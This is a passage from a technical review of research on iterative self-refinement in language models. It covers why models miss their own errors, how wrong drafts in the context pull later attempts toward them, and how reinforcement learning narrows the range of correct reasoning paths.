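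Without feedback, 34 models barely improved. DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to recheck its own steps through reinforcement learning, lost 0.1 percentage points over the five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and reached 31.3%. With guidance, most of the large models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%, so they could evidently revise once they knew what was missing. However, telling a model which criterion it failed may reveal part of the answer as well as where the fault is, so the guided scores probably overstate how much of the difficulty lies in noticing errors.

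On hard mathematics and science questions, correcting errors was the larger problem. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) recorded every case in which a model changed its answer after reviewing its own work or during a debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. They mostly tested models that do not reason at length before answering. In all 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own work on difficult mathematics problems, 65% of its changed answers were wrong.

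In nearly all of these changes, the model replaced one wrong answer with another, and fewer than 2% started from a right answer. The models' failure to find the correct answer limits what a loop can achieve, but it is weak evidence for shared errors of judgement. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model detected an error, since it may have worked the problem again and reached a different result.

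### A model's own errors and those of other models

The most direct evidence for the premise comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, both as solvers and as judges of written solutions. Its main measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the opening example, the first judge accepts 81 right answers and one wrong one, for a gain of 8.8 percentage points, while the judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

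Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging answers from other models in the same family, and most from judging answers from other families. Models that were more accurate solvers accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers but a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers, which general leniency would not explain. Among 108 pairings of solvers and judges from different families, judges also accepted more wrong answers when the two models tended to write similar solutions.

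Lu and colleagues suggest that gains from self-judgement are low partly because newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any error in a finished answer has already survived one check by the same model, so a further check is likely to miss it too. If so, the premise still holds for the refinement loop, but low gains do not necessarily mean that the model is bad at finding its own errors, because it may have fixed the easy ones while solving the problem.

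An outside judge may be more accurate than a model judging its own work because it is more capable, rather than because it is independent. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged pairs of its own revisions and picked the one that should have won in 67.6% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, did so in 80.8%. When the reviser was a larger model, its own judgement and Gemini's were almost equally accurate, at 54.4% and 54.6%.

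A different model may miss the same errors when it judges the work. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a self-play experiment in which the loop's judge went from approving 72% of answers to approving 94%, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and so did a strict panel of three judges.

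### The same error, presented as someone else's

A model may miss an error in its own work because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it has the knowledge and does not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. When a user said that 1 + 1 is 3, a model explained that the answer is 2, but when its own reply already contained the 3, it ended the reply there without correcting it.

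The test has three sets of problems. One consists of trivial questions with planted wrong answers. For another, GPT-4.1 inserted errors into solutions to grade-school word problems. The third uses real errors from model-written solutions to harder mathematics. Tsui's "blind spot" is the proportional drop in success when the error appears as the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (success with own error ÷ success with user's error)

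A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own reply rather than in a user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after the same error in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%. These models did not lack the knowledge to correct the errors, since they could correct the same errors when a user made them.

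Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own reply only 4.5% of the time, but adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%. With its reasoning mode on, it recovered 89.4% of the time. Other reasoning models also had a small blind spot or none. Tsui traces the difference to training data. Ordinary fine-tuning examples are polished answers that almost never use words such as "wait" or "however" to mark a change of mind, while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens of them. Training on examples from reasoning models can reduce the blind spot.

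The benchmark contains only flawed answers, so it doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct one. Most of the errors also came from elsewhere, and the test presented them as the model's own. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so hiding who made the mistake helped only a little with errors of this kind. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Shared errors of that form are harder to fix, because a prompt cannot supply a fact the model doesn't have.

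### False alarms

In programming, a judge can make the opposite error and reject correct work. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* applied the Self-Refine loop to LiveCodeBench problems. The loop did not reliably raise pass@1 and often lowered it. Critics reported nonexistent flaws in working code, and the model introduced bugs when it tried to fix them. A smaller, cheaper critic model made this worse, and the extra rounds of revision cost more than it saved.

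Tests written by a model can also fail correct code. In *ExeCRE* (2026), a solution to one LeetCode problem passed the public and hidden tests but failed a test that the system had generated from an unreliable reference program. *ExeCRE* estimates how reliable each reference program is and discards tests from the doubtful ones. With this filter, GPT-5.2's code kept improving over later rounds. With a rival method that also relied on generated tests, its revised code remained less accurate than the unrevised code.

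Reitich counted such losses by having Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them (8%). When the prompt also included helper material written by Mistral, it broke 100 (28%). The experiment could not show whether the same material would have helped with faulty programs.

In a false alarm, the feedback is wrong but the program is correct, so the two don't share an error. A critic that judged the code exactly as the model did when writing it would have left the working programs unchanged. The first premise therefore doesn't explain most of the damage in these programming experiments.

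### When checking is easier than solving

The main objection to the premise is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Filling in a hard Sudoku takes a long search, but anyone can check a completed grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Similarly, a model that included 9 when adding up the primes below 20 can find the mistake without redoing the sum, by checking whether each number on its list has a divisor other than 1 and itself.

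Lu and colleagues found this difference across tasks. Judging brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles with the same property, and mathematics than on questions of fact, where a judge needs much the same knowledge as a solver. A model that wrongly believes a city is a country's capital will approve that answer because of the same belief that led it to give the answer.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of earlier experiments. They found no study showing that models could correct themselves using feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check one by one. They also found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning. In their view, many of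 the more optimistic studies had used impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons, for example against a deliberately weak first attempt.

This may be why Self-Refine helped GPT-4 with the given-concepts task, where the feedback step could look for each concept in turn, but hardly helped in mathematics. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes a loop in which models write their reasoning as separate steps and locate the faulty one. Without an outside checker, this loop corrected more answers than it made wrong.

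Even when checking helps, a model may recognise fewer right answers than it can produce. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain sampled eight attempts at each of 86 AIME problems and had the model choose one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one on only 41.9%. Its choices were still better than a single attempt, achieving 36% of the improvement a perfect judge would have made, and Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved 43%. A stronger model from another family did 3.5 points better as judge than the solver itself, while a weaker one did 2.3 points worse, so an outside judge has to be competent as well as independent.

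### Whether stronger models make errors that are harder to correct

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) argues that stronger models are worse at correcting their own errors, which would suggest that this weakness won't disappear as models improve. He tested three models on 500 of the longer GSM8K problems and then asked each to correct its own wrong answers. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest, corrected 17% of its 30 errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its 168 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29% of its 148. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic mistakes.

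The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek's 17% is five answers out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 35%, which overlaps the intervals for the other two models. The difference was much larger after up to three rounds of reflection, when DeepSeek had corrected 20% and the others more than 60%. But the models classified their own errors as deep or shallow, and such labels are suspect if the premise is true. None of the three was a leading model by 2026.

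Another, simpler explanation is that each model had to correct a different set of problems, and a strong model's set contains only hard ones. Suppose every model corrects 30% of its errors on easier problems and 15% on hard ones. A weak model with 138 errors on easier problems and 30 on hard ones would correct 27% of them, while a strong model with only the 30 hard ones would correct 15%. These figures are close to Li's, even though the two models in this example are equally good at self-correction. To rule out this explanation, an experiment would have to compare the models on problems that both got wrong.

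Li's data also show that a model that recognises more of its errors doesn't necessarily correct more of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected 29% when asked to check its work, while GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and corrected 27%. A model can evidently correct an error without first identifying it, by solving the problem again.

Other results partly support the idea. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training and found that the trained versions accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from judging their own work, although they became better at judging models from other families. Jain found that the stronger of his two solvers had a wider gap between how often it produced a correct answer and how often it chose one. However, that gap is measured in absolute points, and a model that produces more correct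 answers has more of them to overlook. Liu and Meng's measurements also do not follow a simple order of strength, since o3-mini gained from revision and the more capable GPT-5 lost. All of these models predate the flagship systems of late 2026.

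## Second premise: failed attempts in the context draw later attempts toward them

Most refinement loops keep the failed attempt in the model's context when it tries again, on the assumption that seeing a mistake helps the model avoid it. The second premise is that the failed attempt also pulls the next one toward similar errors. Cheng and colleagues call this pull contextual drag.

A plausible reason for this effect is that a language model learns to predict text from the text before it, and most of its training text is consistent. For example, a proof that introduces coordinates in its first line goes on to use them. Following the context is therefore usually right, which is why a worked example in a prompt helps. Cheng and colleagues attribute contextual drag to this reliance on coherent context, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* offers a similar explanation for self-conditioning.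 If they are right, wrong drafts do harm for the same reason that correct ones help, and it will be hard to remove the harm without losing some of the benefit.

### The cost of a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on eight tasks: four mathematics competitions, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about code, and an arithmetic puzzle. They used problems that strong open models sometimes failed. Each model attempted the same problems both from scratch and after checking one or two incorrect drafts. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the models on ten problems from the 2024 AIME.

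| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of two open models from OpenAI, lost two-thirds of its accuracy after a single wrong draft. On one competition, GPT-5 produced one fewer correct solution out of 160. On the other three, it lost about six percentage points on two and gained one point on the third. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points in mathematics, although two small ones did slightly better with a wrong draft on one competition.

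The drop also appears on sets much larger than ten problems. On 653 arithmetic puzzles, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 41.6%. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 78.5% to 43.4% with one wrong draft and to 25.5% with two. Taking more samples didn't make up the loss. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B's pass@5 was 83.1% without a draft and 40.0% after a wrong one.

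Most of GPT-OSS-20B's loss, however, appeared only when it had to write out a verification of the draft first. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check the draft, the model scored 41.3% on the same problems after one wrong draft. They suggest that verification can hurt because it makes responses longer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the instruction instead helped Nvidia's Nemotron-32B, which scored 49.4% with it and 39.4% without it, compared with 66.8% when there was no draft.

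### What a new solution takes from the old one

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models repeated a draft's errors by comparing the structure of solutions to the Game of 24. In this puzzle, the player uses addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24 from four given numbers, using each number once.

If the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, the draft might give 6 × 4 + 3 − 2, which is 25. This expression can be drawn as a tree, with the last operation (the subtraction) at the top and the numbers at the ends of the branches. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation.

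| New answer | Value | Distance from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 4 − 3 + 2 | 23 | 2 |
| 3 × (6 + 4 − 2) | 24 | 4 |

The first answer keeps the draft's plan of starting from 6 × 4 and adjusting, and changes only the two signs. The second abandons that plan, and reaching it from the draft requires removing the multiplication and the 3 from inside the expression and adding both back on the outside.

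The models' answers were still closer to the draft than fresh answers were after Cheng and colleagues deleted the prompt's permission to reuse sound parts of the draft, which might have explained the gap. The gap also remained when the model read two wrong drafts and they measured the distance to the nearer one. Together with the loss of accuracy, this suggests that the models were following the draft's reasoning and not merely getting distracted by extra text. A small distance alone is not a fault, since the correct answer may be only one change away from a wrong draft.

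### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a reliable warning removes contextual drag, as it should if the model is only failing to notice the error. In a rewritten prompt, they told the model several times that the draft's final answer was incorrect and instructed it not to copy that answer.

The warning helped four of the six models on the AIME problems, but none matched its accuracy with no draft. Nemotron-32B came closest, with 76.9% against 83.8%. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warning (25.0%) than without it (43.8%). On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, five of the six models did better with a wrong draft and a warning than with no draft. The warning may have helped by ruling out one of the four options, leaving only three to consider. However, it brought no such gain on GPQA, which is also multiple-choice.

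Cheng and colleagues also looked separately at the runs in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% in these runs on the 2024 AIME, ten points above its fresh accuracy, so the wrong draft may even have helped. GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, still far below its fresh accuracy of 51.9%. Selecting these runs favours the model, since a run with a correct verdict is more likely to be a good run in general. Nemotron's gain is therefore hard to interpret, while GPT-OSS-20B's loss is more striking because it occurred despite this advantage.

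Contextual drag therefore doesn't depend on the first premise, since it can occur even when the judgement of the draft is correct.

### Many rounds

Cheng and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B in an actual refinement loop, where each output became the draft for the next round, whether it was right or wrong. The model's accuracy gradually declined over the rounds, while majority voting among its independent attempts improved steadily as the number of attempts grew.

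Their other measurements suggest why. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B reached the right answer in 17.5% of runs after a wrong draft and in 73.1% after a correct one, so it spoiled 26.9% of correct drafts. By the two-rate account given under the first premise, a loop with those rates of correcting and spoiling drafts would settle at an accuracy of about 39%, below the 51.9% the model achieved with no draft. If wrong drafts had no effect and the model still solved 51.9% of the problems after reading one, the loop would settle at about 66%. The contextual drag in these measurements is enough to turn an improving loop into a declining one. These estimates are rough because the drafts came from other models and the rates surely differ from problem to problem.

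Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, varied how often the model saw the same mistake. They inserted a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it earlier, then asked the question again, and repeated this exchange up to five times without saying whether the answer was right. They tested three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy fell by 10–42% after one inserted mistake and by 24–62% after five, depending on the model.

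They also counted how many of the models' wrong answers on GPQA matched the inserted one. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third would have matched. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the share was 70% after two repetitions, 90% after five and 99% after ten. Its answers also became less varied. The entropy over the four options, which can be at most 2 bits, fell from 0.86 to 0.20 after five repetitions and to zero after ten, which means the answers had collapsed onto a single option without any change to the model's weights.

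A conversation that repeats the same question and reply several times resembles a set of worked examples, and the model may just be continuing the pattern. A loop that marks each attempt as wrong doesn't set up such a pattern, so these figures probably overstate the effect of earlier attempts when there is feedback.

### The same wrong program, ten times

Models do repeat identical errors in loops with feedback. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) examines GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repaired their own programs over ten attempts, on four programming benchmarks. The models received either only a critique of the current program or the critique and the full refinement history. Of the programs the models never repaired, about 38% came back as the same wrong program in all ten attempts without the history, compared with about 49% with it.

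The difference between the two conditions is the better evidence for the premise, because a model can also repeat a program when it has no better idea. In the study, recovery depended mostly on the task. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had already passed than if all of them had failed. The longer history didn't raise the overall recovery rate, and on the competition problems, which were among the harder ones, it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points. More than half of the total improvement came from the first round of repair.

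*MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar repetition in a replication of Reflexion, the loop in which a model writes notes on its failures for the next trial. On a set of short programming tasks, the model repeated the same faulty loops, indexing mistakes and off-by-one errors. The paper calls this "mode collapse across iterations" and lists it as one of Reflexion's two main failings, but in the terms used here it is closer to overfitting to past errors through the context. The paper describes the cases without counting them, and it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were already old by then. The same model also wrote the notes, which often restated the faulty reasoning, so the first premise may explain some of the repetition.

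Even so, Reflexion raised the scores in their replication, so a loop can repeat errors on the problems it fails and still solve more problems overall. GPT-3.5 went from 32% to 44% on 100 difficult questions about Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4 went from 81.7% to 89.4% on the programming tasks.

### Narrowing after a correct example

Correct solutions in the context can also draw later attempts toward them. Nam and colleagues wrote a correct but unusual solution to each of five programming problems. One problem was to determine whether a string made of the letters a, b and c had a certain property. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally solved it by counting the letters out of place. The sample solution instead listed all six possible strings with their answers, and after seeing it, Claude reproduced the list exactly.

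They then counted the distinct programs among 50 attempts at each problem. Without an example, Claude produced 13, 3, 27, 45 and 8 distinct programs on the five problems. When the sample solution had appeared five times as its own earlier reply, it produced 1, 1, 1, 4 and 16. GPT-4.1's count fell from 44 to 3 on one problem, and fell less or not at all on the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro still produced at least 38 distinct programs on every problem.

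The count treats two programs as different if they differ by a single character, so a high count is only weak evidence that a model varied its strategy. But a count of one means that all 50 programs were identical and therefore used the same strategy. The result matters for loops because a model that refines a successful attempt will also tend to stay with that attempt's method, even where another would be better. The demonstration is small, with only five problems chosen for the purpose.

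### Errors in tasks with many steps

Most of the experiments so far involve a second attempt at the same problem, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tests whether earlier errors make a model less accurate at new steps of a long task. The model received a dictionary that mapped common words to integers. On each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models performed the first step almost perfectly. After that, accuracy dropped, and within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

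A long context might have been the cause, so the researchers replaced the history with one in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which shows the effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors in the history increased. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes carried forward in the sum do not alone explain the drop.

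Larger models could continue for longer, but only models that reasoned before answering avoided the effect. This seems to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose models all reasoned at length and mostly suffered from it, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. When adding one number to a total, a reasoning model can check the dictionary and redo the sum, whatever it wrote before. A failed solution to an olympiad problem contains a whole plan, and the model may have no quick way to find where it goes wrong.

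Jia and Mu (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, made one step wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of error inserted. A model trained to reason was again less susceptible. These errors were within a single attempt, but the results suggest that a model follows a mistake more readily when it could not easily have reached the answer another way. Nam and colleagues, in contrast, found that a model's initial accuracy on a question did not reliably predict whether it would resist an inserted mistake, and was even less predictive the more often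 the mistake appeared.

### How far the evidence supports the premise

These experiments leave little doubt that a wrong attempt in the context can lower accuracy. Whether it does so in an ordinary refinement loop, and by how much, is less certain.

This evidence is limited because many of the wrong drafts were not the model's own. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's losses in the table all followed drafts by other models. A model's own errors might have a stronger effect, because they follow its habits, or they might add little, because the model would have made them anyway. Nam and colleagues' tests on code and spatial reasoning are closer to a real loop, because the inserted mistake was usually the model's own most common one. It seems to matter little who made the mistake. In spatial reasoning, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% when the mistake appeared as their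 own earlier reply, and 39% when it appeared as a user's suggestion.

Cheng and colleagues' choice of problems also makes the effect look larger than it would on a whole test. They kept 10 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. Problems that the strong models always solve provide no wrong drafts, and accuracy can't fall on problems they never solve. However, a refinement loop can only help on problems that the model sometimes solves, so the selected problems are the relevant ones for judging loops.

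The most important limit on the premise is that the strongest models lost little accuracy. GPT-5 and the two Gemini models stayed within eight percentage points of their fresh accuracy, and in several cases lost nothing. The researchers tested these models only on competition mathematics, most of which they could already solve. If Jia and Mu are right about difficulty, contextual drag might return on problems at the edge of what these models can do. No test here covers the flagship models of late 2026.

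Correct drafts bring large gains. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the AIME problems was 21 points higher after a correct draft than without one. Models generally did better when more of the drafts in the context were correct, though some still struggled when wrong drafts outnumbered correct ones. A loop that starts with mostly correct attempts could therefore benefit from its context overall.

Models also tend to improve their programs when they get feedback from running the code. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models the error messages from their failed programs and up to five attempts at each task, and the pass rate rose for all seven. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports steady improvement over the rounds for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, while non-reasoning models soon stopped improving. The models fixed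 syntax errors and crashes quickly but often left errors in the algorithm. These results are weaker evidence against the premise than they seem, because if a loop stops as soon as a program passes its tests, the pass rate cannot fall. Testing whether the failed attempts helped or hindered would require comparing five rounds of repair with five fresh attempts.

### What the prompt asks for

The wording of the request can also change the outcome. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models revise their work over 12 turns. Some prompts were only vague requests to improve the work, and others were specific instructions, such as to make the code faster or explain each step of a proof in more detail.

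In programming, the models did best on the first turn. When told to make its code faster, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 90% of the tasks at first, but by the fourth turn the stronger models' pass rates had often fallen close to zero. When requests were vague, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. In mathematics, accuracy rose. Claude's average across the different prompts went from 32.4% to 45.2%, and most of the new solutions appeared after the seventh turn. Asking the models to elaborate worked best by far, and three of them ended above 70%. Accuracy stayed at around 20% or lower when the prompt asked for an alternative method, although such a prompt might be expected to help a model abandon a failed approach.

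From the second turn on, the models saw only their previous output and the instruction, not the original task. A model that can't see what a program is supposed to do may easily change something that the tests require, so the collapse in programming shouldn't be attributed to contextual drag. The gains in mathematics are also uncertain, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached 82% on olympiad-level problems that it had rarely solved at first, and another language model did the grading. If the gains are real, they show that a model can recover from a wrong solution over many rounds, provided the prompt makes it go through the steps again.

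### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to clean up the draft before the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revised version in its context. In the second, the model wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that seemed correct and fit the strategy.

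Filtering worked more reliably than revising, probably because the strategy came from a clean context. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% with no draft and 34.2% after a wrong one. Filtering raised the score back to 58.4%, while revising lowered it to 27.0%. On MMLU-Redux, filtering did not help the same model. Both methods at least double the computation. When filtering only restores the accuracy the model had without a draft, the developer could get the same result with less computation by deleting the draft. Filtering is worth the extra computation only when it exceeds that accuracy, as it did for Nemotron-32B on one of the competitions, where accuracy rose from 80.4% without a draft to 92.0%.

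Another approach is to train the model to start over when a draft is wrong. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with a correct draft and half with an incorrect one. When the draft was correct, the example's reasoning confirmed it and reused its answer. When the draft was incorrect, the reasoning rejected it and continued with a solution the model had written without seeing the draft. After this training, accuracy following a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but by only two to seven points on the other three competitions. GRPO on the same mathematics problems, with a reward only for correct answers, produced smaller gains or, in one case, the same gain.

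The training made the model better at ignoring bad drafts, but it also removed most of the benefit of good ones, even though half of the training examples showed the model how to use them. When the model was given a correct draft, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 73.1% before training to 50.6% after it, about what the original model achieved with no draft. One would expect this trade-off if the harm from bad drafts and the benefit from good ones both come from the same reliance on context.

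Nam and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the prompts during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. When the context contained mistakes attributed to the model, models trained this way were on average 43% more accurate than models trained with ordinary RLVR. Gemma 2 2B improved from 4% to 34% on GPQA, but Qwen3-4B barely changed on the tests of logical reasoning. The training also didn't necessarily help models correct their own answers over several live rounds. Nam and colleagues explain that a model can learn to withstand a misleading context without becoming able to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

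Ozer and colleagues replaced Reflexion's single reflection with a debate among several critics, all played by the same model under different prompts. With GPT-3.5, this raised the score from 44% to 47% on the Wikipedia questions and from 76.4% to 82.6% on the programming tasks. The debate changes what the model reads about its failed attempt, but the next attempt still depends on a description of that failure.

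A loop can also discard failed attempts altogether. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse such a loop for multi-step tasks. If a check rejects a step, the model retries it from the last accepted result, without seeing the rejected attempt. This prevents contextual drag from rejected work, but a wrong step that passes the check stays in the context. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each attempt has a 50% chance of rejection, and the model can try each step up to 12 times. If one in 5,000 accepted steps is wrong, the loop completes the whole task without error about 96% of the time. If one in 100 is wrong, that falls to about 36%, and more retries would hardly help because they don't make the accepted steps more reliable.

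## Third premise: training on approved reasoning favours paths that are already likely

Shared errors and contextual drag cannot cause harm if the checker judges every answer correctly and the model makes each attempt in a fresh context. According to the third premise, training still narrows the range of reasoning, because most of the approved examples come from the correct paths that the model already takes most often.

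Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra in 50% of its attempts and with geometry in 10%, and gets the other 40% wrong. Out of 100 attempts, the checker approves about 50 algebraic solutions and ten geometric ones. This imbalance alone does not narrow the model's range of methods, because a model that learned to reproduce those 60 solutions in the same proportions would still use algebra five times as often as geometry. The range narrows only if training increases that ratio.

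### The ideal result of training keeps the ratio

Reinforcement learning often combines two aims, a high reward and a small distance from the starting policy, p0. Together they form the objective

Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log(p(y) ÷ p0(y))

The first sum is the average reward, where r(y) is 1 for a correct path y and 0 for a wrong one. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number b sets the weight of this penalty.

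To find the best policy, one sets the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. This makes log(p(y) ÷ p0(y)) equal to r(y) ÷ b plus a constant, so the best policy is

p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y) ÷ b) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Algebra and geometry earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. With b = 0.5, the model would use algebra in 76% of attempts and geometry in 15%, and 8% would be wrong. As b shrinks towards zero, the shares approach 83%, 17% and zero. Algebra stays five times as common as geometry throughout. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that equally rewarded answers also keep their ratios when the penalty measures the distance between the policies in the opposite direction.

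Without any penalty, the objective no longer favours one mixture of correct paths over another. A policy that uses only algebra earns full reward, and so does one that splits its attempts evenly between the two methods. The course of training determines which policy the model ends up with.

### Ordinary gradient steps favour the leading path

Training changes the policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. In the simplest model of this, each path i has its own adjustable number θ_i, and a "softmax" turns these numbers into probabilities:

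p_i = exp(θ_i) ÷ Σ exp(θ_j)

If J is the average reward, the gradient of J with respect to θ_i is p_i(r_i − J). The push on a path is therefore its reward relative to the average, multiplied by how often the model takes it. For two correct paths, log(p1 ÷ p2) equals θ1 − θ2, so a step changes it in proportion to

(p1 − p2)(1 − J)

This is positive whenever the first path is more common and the model still makes some mistakes. In the example, J is 0.6. The push is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for algebra, 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for geometry and −0.24 for the wrong attempts, treated as a single path. The log-ratio of algebra to geometry grows by 0.16 times the step size, so a step of size 1 raises the ratio from 5 to about 5.9.

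The table compares the ideal policy with the result of many small gradient steps at the same accuracy.

| Accuracy | Algebra, ideal | Geometry, ideal | Algebra, gradient steps | Geometry, gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 15.0% | 82.3% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 82.5% | 16.5% | 96.1% | 2.9% |

Under the gradient steps, geometry becomes slightly more common at first, then falls well below its starting share, even though it never produces a wrong answer. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, algebra is 33 times as common as geometry. The factor (1 − J) slows this change as mistakes become rare but never stops it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With large groups, this changes the speed of training but not the path the shares follow, because it scales the updates to both methods equally.

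If two correct paths start out equally likely, the formula favours neither, but random sampling soon makes one more likely. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analysed a softmax policy with several equally good options and one bad one. They proved that, with small enough steps and no KL penalty, both a simplified GRPO and the older algorithm REINFORCE end up always choosing the same good option. With a penalty, REINFORCE settles on a policy that keeps the good options in their initial proportions, as the ideal optimum does, so the penalty can preserve variety among good options but cannot add any.

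A language model uses the same weights for all its reasoning rather than a separate number for each path, so reinforcing an algebraic solution may also strengthen steps that a geometric one uses. The formula shows the direction of the tendency but is little help in estimating its size in practice.

Shared weights also mean that narrowing on this problem, where it costs nothing, could do harm on another that only geometry can solve.

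### Correct paths that training never samples

The calculation so far uses exact averages, but real training draws only a small group of attempts per problem, so a rare path may be missing by chance, as in model collapse. Geometry, which the model uses in 10% of attempts, would be absent from 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 16. A method used in 1% of attempts would be absent from 85% of groups of 16. When a group contains algebra and some wrong answers but no geometry, training strengthens algebra and gives geometry no credit. Geometry then becomes less common relative to algebra, and so less likely to appear in a later group.

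The problem is worse if the rare path is the only correct one. Every attempt in the group then usually fails, which gives the model nothing to learn from under GRPO. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are the problems a model would have to learn from to extend its abilities. A whole group can fail even on a problem the model can solve. If the model succeeds in 5% of attempts, it will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, but a group of eight will contain no success 66% of the time. With 32 attempts per group, that falls to 19%.

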